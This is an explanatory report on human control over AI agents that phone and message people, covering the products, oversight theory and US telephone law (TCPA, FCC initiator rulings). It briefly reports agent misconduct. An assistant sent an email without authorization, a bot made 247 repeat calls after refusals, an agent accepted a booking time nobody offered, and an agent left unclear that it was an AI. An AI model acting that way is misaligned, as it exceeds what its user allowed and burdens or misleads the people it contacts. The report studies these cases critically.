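# Meaningful human control over AI agents that send messages and place calls

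## How AI agents send messages and place calls

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending an email or dialing a number, to reach a goal a person has given it. A chatbot writes text for whoever prompts it. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* explains that an agent can also operate other programs on that person's behalf. Agents now place phone calls too. An outbound contact is a call, text, email or other message that the agent's side starts. The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent makes the contact, and the recipient is the person who receives it.

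Laws and product designs often try to control messages and calls from AI agents by requiring a human somewhere in the process. A rule may require a person to press the dial button, approve the wording, or be able to interrupt the conversation, and a company can meet any one of these requirements while ignoring the others. "Meaningful human control" is a more demanding standard under which the system's conduct should respond to human reasons, and someone who understands that conduct should be answerable for it. Whether any workable test can distinguish this from a worker clicking a button all day is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of the contact the person handles.

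Agents that make whole calls for ordinary users multiplied in 2026. Google had demonstrated an assistant that said "umm" while phoning a hair salon several years earlier, according to The Indian Express' *Google's Gemini AI assistant can now call businesses for you*. In September, Google released Call for Me, which Oberoi's *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (2026) describes as an early preview for paying US subscribers with a Pixel 11 phone. Meta opened calling to paying subscribers of Muse, an agent that Meta says has more than ten million users, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026). On October 25, Elon Musk announced that Grok Bot could call a business, make a request and send back a summary, as PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* reports.

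### The six steps of an outbound contact

Every outbound contact involves six pieces of work:

1. Choosing recipients: picking whom to contact, and at which number or address.
2. Deciding to make contact: settling that a call or message should go out at all.
3. Composing: working out what to say.
4. Sending or dialing.
5. Conversing: responding to what the recipient says.
6. Stopping: ending the conversation, and also leaving the recipient alone afterwards.

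A person making a phone call does all six and has no reason to notice that they are separate. Software separates them, and current agents do most of them from one instruction. With Muse, the user describes a task by text or voice. The agent then identifies the business, finds the number, picks the details to pass on, dials, works through the phone menu and waits on hold, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*. Google's price-checking feature goes further in choosing recipients, because it calls several businesses and the user need not name any of them. The user fills in a form about, say, a car repair, and Google calls multiple nearby providers and emails back the quotes, which takes about 30 minutes, according to Google's help page. Google (2025) describes a related feature that calls local shops to find out whether they have a product in stock.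 The price-checking calls make no bookings, which limits the damage a bad call can do.

The decision to make contact is the step users have most often kept, since most of these products wait for a request before calling anyone. The request can be loose, though. TechRadar's *'Hi, it's AI speaking'* reports that Base44's Superagent takes a goal and some context, then contacts businesses or customers to pursue it, and can retry unanswered calls on a preset schedule. A person sets that schedule in advance but doesn't decide on each retry. Users can also lose control of this step unintentionally. ENTER.CO's *Instinct por WhatsApp, así funciona el asistente personal* mentions a documented case in which the personal assistant Instinct sent an email without first asking for authorization. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that access to an email account can become, in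 practice, permission to write to people.

A person can read an agent's email before it goes out, because the full text already exists. In a phone call, the model produces its sentences while the other person is talking, so a person can approve only a plan beforehand. CALL-E, a calling tool that other agents can use, works this way. AI Rudder (2026), the company behind it, says that each call goes ahead only after the user approves the plan for that call. The plan still leaves much of the conversation open. In the company's own example, an agent phones a restaurant to move a booking, the host starts to say "Tuesday at..." and pauses to check, and the agent interrupts to accept a time she never gave. AI Rudder's remedy is a report of what the two sides agreed, with the lines of the conversation that support it, which lets the user catch the error only after the call is over.

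Dialing affects what the recipient knows. Call for Me dials from the user's own phone and number, according to The Indian Express, so the call comes from a customer's number even though the voice is not the customer's.

Stopping gets the least attention in product announcements. Smart Customer Service's *Companies Need to Set AI Agent Interaction Policies and Procedures* describes a man who asked a bot to cancel a streaming subscription. The bot phoned the company's contact center, which refused because it required customers to cancel in person. The bot called back, met the same refusal, and then called 247 more times. The story is second-hand, from a LinkedIn post by a technology executive whose company was preparing to sell contact centers a defense against such bots, so the number deserves some caution. The behavior is still plausible, because another call costs almost nothing and the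 instruction "cancel my subscription" sets no limit on attempts.

### Five arrangements

Five concrete arrangements illustrate how much the human share can vary. Any standard of human involvement has to cover all five.

1. The AI interview. A research firm draws up a list of people to survey. A worker clicks to dial each number, and when somebody answers, an AI voice conducts the interview, including the follow-up questions.
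2. Click-to-send texting. Software fills a template with names from a campaign's list and queues the messages. A worker presses a button for each one, at a rate of thousands an hour, and deals with the replies. The industry calls this peer-to-peer texting.
3. The soundboard call. A worker dials and listens to the whole call but never speaks. The recipient hears recorded clips, which the worker selects and plays in response to what the recipient says.
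4. The dentist errand. A user tells a personal assistant to "sort out my dentist appointment". The agent decides that this calls for phoning three clinics, and phones them.
5. The sales campaign. A manager approves a campaign once: the product, the kind of customer, the tone. The agent then picks prospects and sends them texts and emails, each of which the model writes afresh.

The table sets out who does what.

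| Step | AI interview | Click-to-send texting | Soundboard call | Dentist errand | Sales campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing recipients | Research firm | Campaign | Call center | Agent | Agent, within the approved type |
| Deciding to make contact | Research firm | Campaign | Call center | Agent | Manager for the campaign, agent for each message |
| Composing | Firm sets the questions, AI voice words the rest | Software, from a template | Scriptwriter, in advance | Agent | Agent |
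| Sending or dialing | Worker | Worker | Worker | Agent | Agent |
| Conversing | AI voice | Worker | Worker, through clips | Agent | Agent |
| Stopping | AI voice ends the call, firm sets any callbacks | Worker | Worker | Agent | Agent |

What the person does differs greatly among the AI interview, the texting and the soundboard, though all three would rank high on a count of human actions because a person acts on every contact. A worker sending 2,000 texts an hour has 1.8 seconds for each, which is enough to press a button but hardly enough to read a name. The soundboard worker follows everything the recipient says and chooses every reply, though the recipient never hears a live human voice. The AI interview is dialed in the same way, but the AI chooses what to say next.

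The dentist errand is close to what people can already buy. Call for Me can phone a doctor's office to schedule an appointment, Instinct's Concierge service lists getting onto a dentist's cancellation list as an example, and Google's price checks already go to multiple businesses at once. In the errand, however, the user never mentioned a phone call. He may have meant "move Tuesday's check-up". If the agent read his words as "find me a dentist", two clinics where he isn't a patient now have his name and perhaps a description of his toothache. Superagent, which can contact customers toward a goal, is the closest product to the sales campaign. It is unclear what the manager in that case approved, since none of the messages existed at the time.

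### Two interests

People who ask for human control over these systems may be thinking of the principal, whom the agent acts for, or the recipient, whom it contacts. The principal wants the agent to say what he means, book the right day, keep his private details private and commit him to nothing he would refuse. The recipient wants to be called only for good reason and to know who or what is calling.

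Products tend to serve the principal, the user who pays for them. Consumer Reports' *Designing AI Agents That Work for You, Part 1* is unusually explicit about this relationship. It distinguishes the principal, the agent and the counterparty (the business at the other end), and borrows from fiduciary law, which governs people who manage others' affairs, to give the agent duties of loyalty, disclosure and care. The agent owes the first two duties to the user, and the third mainly to the user as well. The proposal would also give businesses a say through channels designed for agents, but companies would have to agree to build them. Until they do, the agent uses the ordinary phone line or inbox.

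The features of actual products fall fairly clearly into those that serve the user and those that serve the recipient. Call for Me gives the user a live transcript and the option to take over, as Oberoi describes, and it shares personal information only with the user's approval. It also serves the recipient by beginning its conversation with a person by disclosing that an AI assistant is calling and for whom. According to AiNews, Google also lets business owners switch off its AI calls in their profile settings, which spares them the calls but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

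CALL-E requires the user's approval, but the user can change the default introduction, in which the tool identifies itself as a voice agent. A check blocks callers from posing as the FBI or 911. A user could still approve every detail of a call without the recipient knowing that the caller is a machine. Muse offers a milder example. In a call to a Volvo dealership that a Meta employee shared in October, the agent said whom it was calling for and that it was transcribing, but Engadget noticed that it never said outright that it was an AI. The employee got his information. Nobody reports whether the dealership minded, though Tom's Guide notes that many businesses hang up on Muse.

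The failures also differ in whether they harm the agent's principal or the people it contacts. The bot that called back 247 times did what its principal asked, and the burden fell on the contact center. Instinct's unauthorized email wronged the user, though the recipient may have noticed nothing odd. Some mistakes hurt both sides, such as a booking on the wrong day that makes a patient miss his appointment and wastes an hour of a clinic's time. But a safeguard's success in protecting one side isn't evidence that it helps the other.

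### The Telephone Consumer Protection Act

The main United States statute protecting recipients is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) implements. Its text, which govinfo publishes as *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, separately restricts autodialers and artificial or prerecorded voices. The definition of an autodialer, or "automatic telephone dialing system", depends on random or sequential number generation and has been litigated many times. The voice restriction applies whatever equipment dialed the number, and the FCC ruled in 2024 that it covers AI-generated voices. Using either an autodialer or such a voice to call a mobile phone requires the called party's prior express consent, as does using an artificial or prerecorded voice on a residential line, with exceptions such as emergencies. *How the FCC and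 FTC regulate AI-powered robocalls*, by Scott, Conley and Apacible-Bernardo, explains that consent to telemarketing must be in writing, that the FCC and the courts have long treated a text message as a call, and that do-not-call rules cover marketing calls even when a person dials by hand. Recipients can sue for their actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court may triple the award if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. At one violation per message, a campaign of 10,000 unlawful texts exposes the sender to between $5 million and $15 million.

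The consent required under the TCPA must come from the called party, so a principal does not supply it by approving every word of an AI-voiced call. The statute's limits on calls do not cover email, so the TCPA can apply to the sales campaign's texts but not to emails with the same wording.

Several of these rules rest on FCC interpretations, which now carry less weight in court. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) lists seven federal appeals courts that had held that district courts must follow the agency's orders interpreting the TCPA. The appeals courts relied on the Hobbs Act, which sends challenges to the validity of such orders straight to them. The Supreme Court rejected that view 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* on June 20, 2025. According to the summary of the holding on SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates,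 Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, district courts in civil enforcement cases must interpret the law for themselves while giving the agency's interpretation "appropriate respect". National Law Review's *SCOTUS Says District Courts Are Not Bound by FCC Orders* (2025) says the decision could dramatically change TCPA class actions. Texting companies can no longer treat a favorable FCC ruling as a guarantee, and plaintiffs cannot count on the 2024 ruling about AI voices to settle a case. Two district courts may reach opposite conclusions about the same product until an appeals court with authority over them decides the point.

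## What makes human control meaningful

A company can promise that people are involved in its AI agent's calls, oversee them, or control them. Because these promises sound alike, a company that keeps only the weakest can easily take credit for the strongest. The table defines each term and gives one case for it. In each of the first four rows, the case has the feature named in that row but none of those below it. The case in the last row has accountability without control.

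| Term | Meaning | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | A person does some part of the work | A worker answers the replies to an agent's texts. The texts go out without her, and she neither supervises the agent nor answers for it. |
| Intervention | A person performs an act that a message needs before it can go out | A worker presses "send" for every text. Checking them isn't her job, she can't stop any, and the firm keeps no record of who pressed. |
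| Oversight | A person supervises the system, usually with authority to influence it | A supervisor follows an AI interviewer's calls on a screen with a broken stop button. Nobody ever asks her about them. |
| Control | The system's conduct answers to human reasons, and someone understands both the system and her responsibility for it | A fraudster's agent phones exactly the people he wants and tells them what he wants. He hides behind false numbers, so nobody can make him explain himself. |
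| Accountability | A person has to explain and justify what happened | A manager demands an explanation from a worker for a text she had no way of stopping. |

This report bases its definitions of oversight and accountability on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which combines work from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. The meaning of control has a longer history, beginning with weapons.

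### From weapons to philosophy

Autonomous weapons, once launched, select and attack targets without further human action. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper in which the British campaign group Article 36 criticized its own government, contains an early demand for "meaningful human control" over these weapons. Ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data, and that such a drone could be entirely legal.

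Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The operator and the planners needed adequate information about the target, the setting and the likely effects. A human had to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who judged the information and carried out the attack had to be accountable for the outcome. The group did not think it was enough to set the mission's parameters beforehand, and argued that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. The sales campaign would fail that standard because it had only a single approval.

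The group Article 36 (2015) insisted that human control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs her to. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, similarly told delegates at a meeting in Geneva that it isn't enough for someone to press a "fire" button "without cognitive clarity or awareness".

Many diplomats liked the phrase "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to give one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They drew on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two philosophers of free will who had asked when a person controls her own actions well enough to be responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza's answer was that the process leading to the action must be able to respond to strong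 reasons for acting otherwise, and that it must be the person's own. An agoraphobe who sees someone outside in need of rescue but can't leave the house fails the first condition. A victim of brainwashing fails the second, because the reasons he responds to may be strong but are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to a person and her machines taken together.

### Tracking and tracing

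Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate the person from the effect. A system that did what someone had reason to want meets this condition only if it would have acted differently had the reasons or the facts been different. They illustrate this with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error on new pictures. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

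A texting agent would fail in the same way if it stopped whenever a recipient replied STOP but carried on when she wrote "please leave me alone, my husband has just died". It tracks the keyword rather than the reason for having it, which is that people should be able to make the messages end.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver can barely respond to anything by the time he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink knowing that he would drive.

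An organization can easily end up with nobody who meets both demands. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could happen in the sales campaign. The vendor's engineers might know that the model sometimes invents discounts but assume that customers check. The manager might know that complaints will come to her but believe that the model never invents anything.

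A system under meaningful human control can still be used to do wrong. If a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, both conditions hold on this account, and he is guilty of a deliberate unlawful attack. The fraudster in the table is an equivalent case for phone calls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and say that these reasons could be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's.

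Disputes about control over calls and messages are mostly about whose reasons count. If only the principal's reasons count, an agent that repeatedly bothers strangers on his orders is fully under control. If the recipient's wish to be left alone also counts, the same agent fails the tracking condition, even if its principal is pleased with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding which reasons are relevant means choosing the norms and values a system should follow. People who agree on what "control" means can therefore still disagree about whether a particular sales agent is under it.

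### What the overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system, people included. Someone who wants to know whether one particular worker is doing any good needs conditions that apply to the worker. Sterz and colleagues give four. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person must have in order to do that:

- Causal power. She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".
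- Epistemic access. She knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
- Self-control. She can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep her mind on it.
- Fitting intentions. She wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to the interests of everyone concerned.

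On one account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, but an effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. A worker who knows that a text is misleading and could stop it, but sends it to earn a bonus, is fully responsible yet useless as a safeguard. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that interface designers may be unable to prevent this, and suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. That seems optimistic when a firm pays its workers for each message they send.

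The user of a personal assistant is usually also its overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents which ask for approval blur the line between user and overseer. For example, a user whose agent calls clinics to book an appointment wants the appointment, but is also the only person in a position to ask whether the clinics should get these calls.

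### The five arrangements

The next table applies both sets of conditions to the five arrangements. The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues apply to a person, so each row names one. The entries are judgments based only on the basic facts of each arrangement, and small changes in those facts would change several entries.

| Arrangement and person | Causal power | Knowledge | Self-control | Fitting intentions | Tracking | Tracing |
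|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview, worker | Can refuse to dial, nothing afterwards | Takes no part in the conversation | Yes | Unclear | Depends on how the AI voice responds to people | Possibly someone at the research firm |
| Click-to-send texting, worker | Only if she may skip a message | 1.8 seconds per text | Weak, because the work is monotonous | Weak if she is paid for speed | The campaign's reasons, through the template | Campaign staff |
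| Soundboard call, worker | Yes, within the clips | Hears everything | Yes | Depends on sales pressure | Yes, within the clips | Worker and scriptwriter |
| Dentist errand, user | Before the calls, little during them | Doesn't know there will be calls | Yes | Yes, for himself | Fails if he meant his existing appointment | Doubtful |
| Sales campaign, manager | Can halt the campaign | Hasn't seen the messages | Yes | Torn between sales and recipients | Product, type of customer and tone, perhaps no more | Only if she understands how the agent picks and writes |

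The soundboard gives the worker the most meaningful control even though it plays recorded clips, which counts slightly against the view that a live voice is what matters. If the recipient starts to cry, the worker can end the call. The worker can't do this in the AI interview because their part is over before the recipient could start crying.

The two sets of conditions can give different results for click-to-send texting. The worker is a poor overseer by Sterz and colleagues' conditions, with neither the time to read the texts nor much reason to. But the campaign's staff may know exactly what the template says, who will receive it and who will be angry about it, which could satisfy both tracking and tracing. Both results can be right because the texts can be under somebody's control even if the worker contributes nothing to that control.

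In the dentist errand, by contrast, the user means well and has enough self-control, but he doesn't know that his request will set off three phone calls. The developer knows that the agent can phone people, but probably doesn't think of these calls as hers. The sales manager, who must meet a sales target and also protect strangers from unwanted texts, has what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict. Their example is a hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and prevent unfairness, duties that conflict when fairness means inviting someone who looks less suitable.

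### The clicker and the absent principal

A person can act on every outgoing message without controlling whether it is sent. For example, a worker might see each text on a screen with a single button to send it, and not be allowed to decline. If she doesn't press the button within five seconds, the software passes the message to another worker who presses it, so the recipient gets the text whatever the first worker does.

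If the worker has a working "don't send" button but the firm can dismiss her for using it, she still has causal power, because Sterz and colleagues distinguish a pseudo-option from one that is real but unattractive. It is less clear whether she could reasonably use that power. Fischer and Ravizza count coercive threats among the things that excuse people, and the threat of losing her wages may or may not be serious enough to qualify. An inspector who looked only at the software would see no difference between this firm and one that praised its workers for declining to send messages.

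In the other case, a man goes hiking for a month without a phone and leaves an agent to handle his calls and messages. Every call it makes is exactly as he would have wanted, and no human intervenes in any of them. Whether he has control depends on why the agent gets them right.

The tracking condition fails if the agent books the cheapest appointment for everybody, even if the hiker happens to care most about saving money, because it would have booked the same appointment had he cared more about pain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracking with a similar case about knowledge. A television viewer believes that Federer has won this year's Wimbledon final because he has just watched him about to win. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win this year, so the belief is true, but the viewer would have held it even if Federer had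 lost.

Suppose instead that the hiker told the agent what he cares about, and that it would have acted differently if he had told it something else. He also knows what it can do, and accepts that the people it phones may complain to him. Both conditions then hold, so he has control without intervening. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly say that nobody has to be close to the act in space or time. Under Article 36's original standard, applied to phone calls instead of attacks, he would not have control, because no human took a positive action to start each call. So "meaningful human control" has at least two meanings, and they lead to different conclusions about the agents that people are now buying.

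The hiker's control is also fragile. If he decides in the second week to change dentists, he cannot tell the agent, and its calls will keep tracking reasons he no longer has. The thought experiment rules this out by assumption. A real agent would need a way to reach him or instructions that expire.

### Setting control in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept to a "secretary agent" that handles the correspondence of a research-group leader. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She would lose most of its benefit if she approved every action, but looking only at aggregate patterns would give her too coarse a view of what it was doing in her name.

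The example depends on a distinction between proximal reasons, such as a reason to send this draft now, and distal reasons, such as a commitment to look after one's students. The agent has a decent proximal reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The group leader would reject that pattern as soon as she saw it, but no single refusal reveals it, so she would probably have missed it even if she had approved each message.

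Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It states the purposes of the delegation, what the agent may do and whom it may deal with, the values to weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when the agent must return a matter to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. The agenda counts as control only if changing it changes the agent's behavior, which is the tracking condition again. In the dentist errand, the instruction "ask before you phone anyone new" would have been enough.

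This is a philosophical proposal with an invented example, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge its limits. The routine is demanding for a person without support, and it can decay into "oversight theatre", with tidy agendas and inspection records that change nothing. Few people will write a statement of values to get a dental appointment. The account also covers only a single human principal, so it excludes the sales campaign if the principal is a company, and it might exclude a call in which the agent negotiates with another agent at the clinic.

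### Objections

If the hiker can have control from a mountain, there seems little point in requiring a human at the moment of contact, since good design could provide control instead. In the same argument about weapons, Roorda thought commanders could keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch, while Peter Asaro and others insisted on a human decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who report this debate, agree with Roorda that distance doesn't destroy control, but they deny that existing procedures are sufficient, because a procedure can't ensure that the commander understands the weapon. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also allows for indirect control, in which a system's behavior reflects the will of its designers or of legislators.

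Designers can also simplify the environment a system works in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that can't cope with cyclists. Google's price-checking calls are similarly limited, since they make no bookings. The objection is strong against a rule that requires a click for every such harmless call. It's much weaker for an agent that writes new messages to strangers, because its designers can prepare only for situations they have thought of.

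Another complaint is that putting a human in the process mostly provides someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it, even though she had little control over it. The click-to-send worker is an obvious candidate for this role if the log has her name beside every text.

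A person who clicks to approve an agent's action can use the concept of meaningful human control to defend herself against blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that blaming someone who lacks the relevant control can be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Their tracing condition covers the whole chain of people involved, and it requires designers to make it feasible for users to check the system. On Sterz and colleagues' account, a person who clicks but has no causal power is not responsible at all.

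Some workers seem to feel this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than overseers who had such a choice. However, an employer can still use the log to hold workers responsible, regardless of how they feel.

Baum and colleagues would spread responsibility more widely. They do not treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so the principal and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. The principal must explain herself even if she did everything right, although owing an explanation is different from deserving blame. This seems fair for a professional with a secretary agent, but it is harder on the man with the toothache, who would owe three clinics an explanation for calls he never imagined.

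The most practical objection is that the concept is too vague to enforce. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks" from Article 36's phrase, and then disagreed about whether they meant control over attacks, weapon systems or certain functions of those systems. Messages raise the same ambiguity, because the sales manager controls the campaign but no individual text in it. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, add that tracking and tracing only partly address problems that arise in the moment between a person and a machine. They knew of no instrument for measuring how responsive a system is to the people it works with.

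Sterz and colleagues reply that the vagueness is deliberate. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and a factory robot needs a different kind of supervision from a tool that ranks university applicants. That is a good philosophical reason to leave the threshold open, as they do. Courts manage with vague standards such as reasonable care, but they have had many cases in which to work out what those standards mean. A texting company that faces $500 per message needs to know beforehand whether its human control is sufficient. Under this concept, the clicker who may never decline lacks meaningful control, while the soundboard worker who ends a call when the recipient is upset has it. For the many arrangements in between, the concept provides good questions but no way to score them. Data protection law has adopted a standard of this sort regardless, while telephone law has mostly relied on things that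 are easier to observe, such as what the equipment does and whether a person dialed.

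## Who initiates the call or message

Under telephone law, whether a machine placed a call and whose call it was are separate questions. If a worker clicks a button to send texts, the clicks may be evidence that a human sent them, but they don't establish whether the texts were the campaign's or those of the company whose software queued them.

The question matters because the TCPA places the duty to obtain consent on whoever makes the contact. Its voice restrictions apply to those who "make any call" to mobile phones or "initiate any telephone call" to residential lines, as the opinion in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (FindLaw) explains. According to *What Does It Mean to Make a Voice Call* (Goldman, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which decided the case in January 2026, took both verbs to refer to how a call begins. That leaves open who begins a call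 when a user, an app and a phone company each contribute to it.

### The FCC's test

The FCC first answered this in a 2013 ruling on a petition from Dish Network, a satellite television company. A person initiates a call by taking the steps needed to place it physically. Someone with only a minor role in the chain of causes generally does not. The FCC's *DECLARATORY RULING AND ORDER* (2015) turned this into two questions, to be answered from all the circumstances of the particular call:

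1. Who took the steps necessary to physically place it?
2. Was anyone else so involved in placing it that the law should treat them as having initiated it?

A company can therefore initiate a call that somebody else dialed. The FCC added that a company may be found to have initiated a call partly because it helped clients fake their caller ID or knowingly let them use its calling platform for unlawful purposes.

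District courts have not had to follow this test since *McLaughlin*, but parties and judges were still using versions of it in the summer and fall of 2026.

### Three apps

The FCC applied the test to three smartphone apps, each of which sent texts that the recipients hadn't requested.

YouMail was a voicemail app that could automatically text a reply to people who left a message. The user decided whether to send replies, which categories of callers would get them, how his name would appear and whether to add a message, such as when he would be free. YouMail then sent each text without asking him again. The FCC held that the user initiated these texts, because YouMail did not control the recipients, timing or content. YouMail added a link to its website, where recipients could opt out, but the FCC considered the link too small a part of the message to matter.

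Glide was a video messaging app that invited its users' contacts to join. One commenter told the FCC that, until late July 2013, Glide had texted everyone in a user's address book, unless the user opted out, to claim that the user had "something to show you on Glide". Glide replied that its users chose whether, when and to whom to send invitations, and could edit the suggested wording. The FCC ruled on the automatic texts and held that Glide initiated them, because the user had no discernible part in deciding to send them, choosing who got them or writing them.

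TextMe also sent invitations, but only after the user tapped "invite your friends", chose all of their friends or particular ones, and tapped another button to send. The FCC called it "a reason for concern" that TextMe wrote the invitations, and warned that TextMe might be liable to the extent that its wording was advertising. But the FCC concluded that the user initiated the messages, because the user's choices in effect programmed TextMe's dialer.

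| | YouMail | Glide, automatic version | TextMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to send | User, in the settings | Glide | User |
| To whom | User, by category of caller | Glide, to every contact | User, all contacts or a selection |
| When | On an incoming voicemail | Glide | User |
| Wording | Mostly the user | Glide | TextMe |
| Whose system sent it | YouMail's | Glide's | TextMe's |
| Initiator | User | Glide | User |

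All three companies' systems sent the messages, so that can't explain the different results. The number of recipients can't explain them either, because a TextMe user who picked "all" could text as many people as Glide did. Who wrote the message seems to matter less than who decided to send it and who chose the recipients, since TextMe wrote its invitations and still was not treated as the initiator.

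The user doesn't have to approve each text to count as its initiator. A YouMail user might have chosen the settings months before a reply went out. But the FCC stressed that the service only reacted to calls, sending each reply to a person who had just called the user. A standing instruction to contact strangers isn't limited in this way.

The FCC's TextMe ruling gives companies an easy way to shift responsibility onto their users. Two or three taps were enough to make the user responsible, and the FCC did not ask whether he had read the invitation or knew that the law might require his friends' consent. The same order makes clear that being in someone's address book is not consent, but recipients are unlikely to sue a friend over an invitation. In discussing smartphones elsewhere in the order, the FCC noted that it had no evidence of lawsuits against individual consumers for typical phone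 use. The recipient can therefore have no claim against the company, only one against a friend she would never sue.

### Collect calls

An AI agent's call is more like a call that a company's machine places on someone else's behalf than like a text invitation. The FCC considered two collect-call services, 3G Collect and GTL, the latter for prisoners. A caller gave the service a number, and the service phoned it, played a recording that announced a collect call, and connected the two people if the recipient accepted. The FCC held that the caller, rather than the service, made the call, because the caller supplied the number and controlled the conversation once it began. The recording was part of that call, so the service did not need consent to play it.

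GTL also phoned recipients itself when it had no way to bill them. It ended the prisoner's attempt, then called the recipient up to three times over three days to set up a prepaid account. The FCC did not treat these as the prisoner's calls. It said that GTL's recorded follow-ups to mobile phones needed the recipient's consent, but exempted them on conditions including no charge to the recipient, no marketing, no more than three notifications per attempted call and immediate respect for opt-outs.

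This suggests that a person can initiate the first call in a series without initiating the rest. An agent that redials a busy clinic at the user's request is probably still making the user's call. If the developer has programmed the agent to phone the clinic again next week to ask how the visit went, the developer's role in that call seems closer to GTL's.

### The dentist errand

Suppose the man with the dentist errand tells his agent, "Call Dr. Patel's office and move Tuesday's check-up to Friday." He has decided to have a call made, whom to call and roughly when. Under the FCC's reasoning, he is the initiator, whether the call leaves from his own phone or from a server. The collect-call ruling fits well until the clinic answers. After that the agent does the talking, which the collect-call services never did, but TextMe wrote its invitations and still wasn't the initiator. This result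 might change if the developer had the agent recommend the app to the receptionist, because the FCC was most worried about companies that use their users' messages to advertise themselves.

Now suppose he says, "Phone some dentists and get me the earliest appointment," and the agent picks three clinics out of perhaps hundreds. He has chosen to have calls made and what kind of recipient to call, but not which clinics. YouMail's users also chose recipients by category, and TextMe's could select all their contacts without looking at the names. But those recipients were on a list the user already had, or had just phoned him. Here the agent selects the recipients, and control over recipients was one of the things YouMail lacked when the FCC cleared it. The user still looks like the likelier initiator, because he asked for phone calls and the category is narrow. A court could reasonably disagree,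 particularly if the developer ranked the clinics according to who paid it.

In the original errand, the user says only "sort out my dentist appointment", and the agent decides to phone three clinics. This resembles the automatic version of Glide, because he chose neither the calls nor the clinics. But he played some part by setting the goal, and the calls are an attempt to achieve it, whereas Glide's texts recruited customers for Glide.

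The bigger difficulty is that in each ruling the FCC divided choices between a user and a company that had written a fixed rule. Glide's staff knew the app would text every contact because they had built it to, but nobody at the agent's developer decided to phone these clinics or knew they existed. The model chose to call them based on the man's words. One could attribute that choice to the developer, who built and runs the model, or to the man, whose goal it was pursuing. The FCC did not address this question in the app rulings, because none of the three apps chose how to reach a goal.

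An agent might also act without a request, for example by phoning a dentist after noticing in its user's calendar that he hasn't seen one for a year. If he had earlier switched on a setting such as "book my check-ups when they're due", he could fairly argue that he initiated the call, like the YouMail user. Otherwise, Glide is the closest precedent, and the developer would probably be the initiator.

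A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by showing the user the three clinics and asking him to confirm. CALL-E's approval step for each call plan is similar. Confirmation would make the errand much more like TextMe and give the man a chance to say that he only wanted to move Tuesday's check-up. But he might also tap "yes" without reading, and nothing in the TextMe ruling suggests that this would change who initiated the calls.

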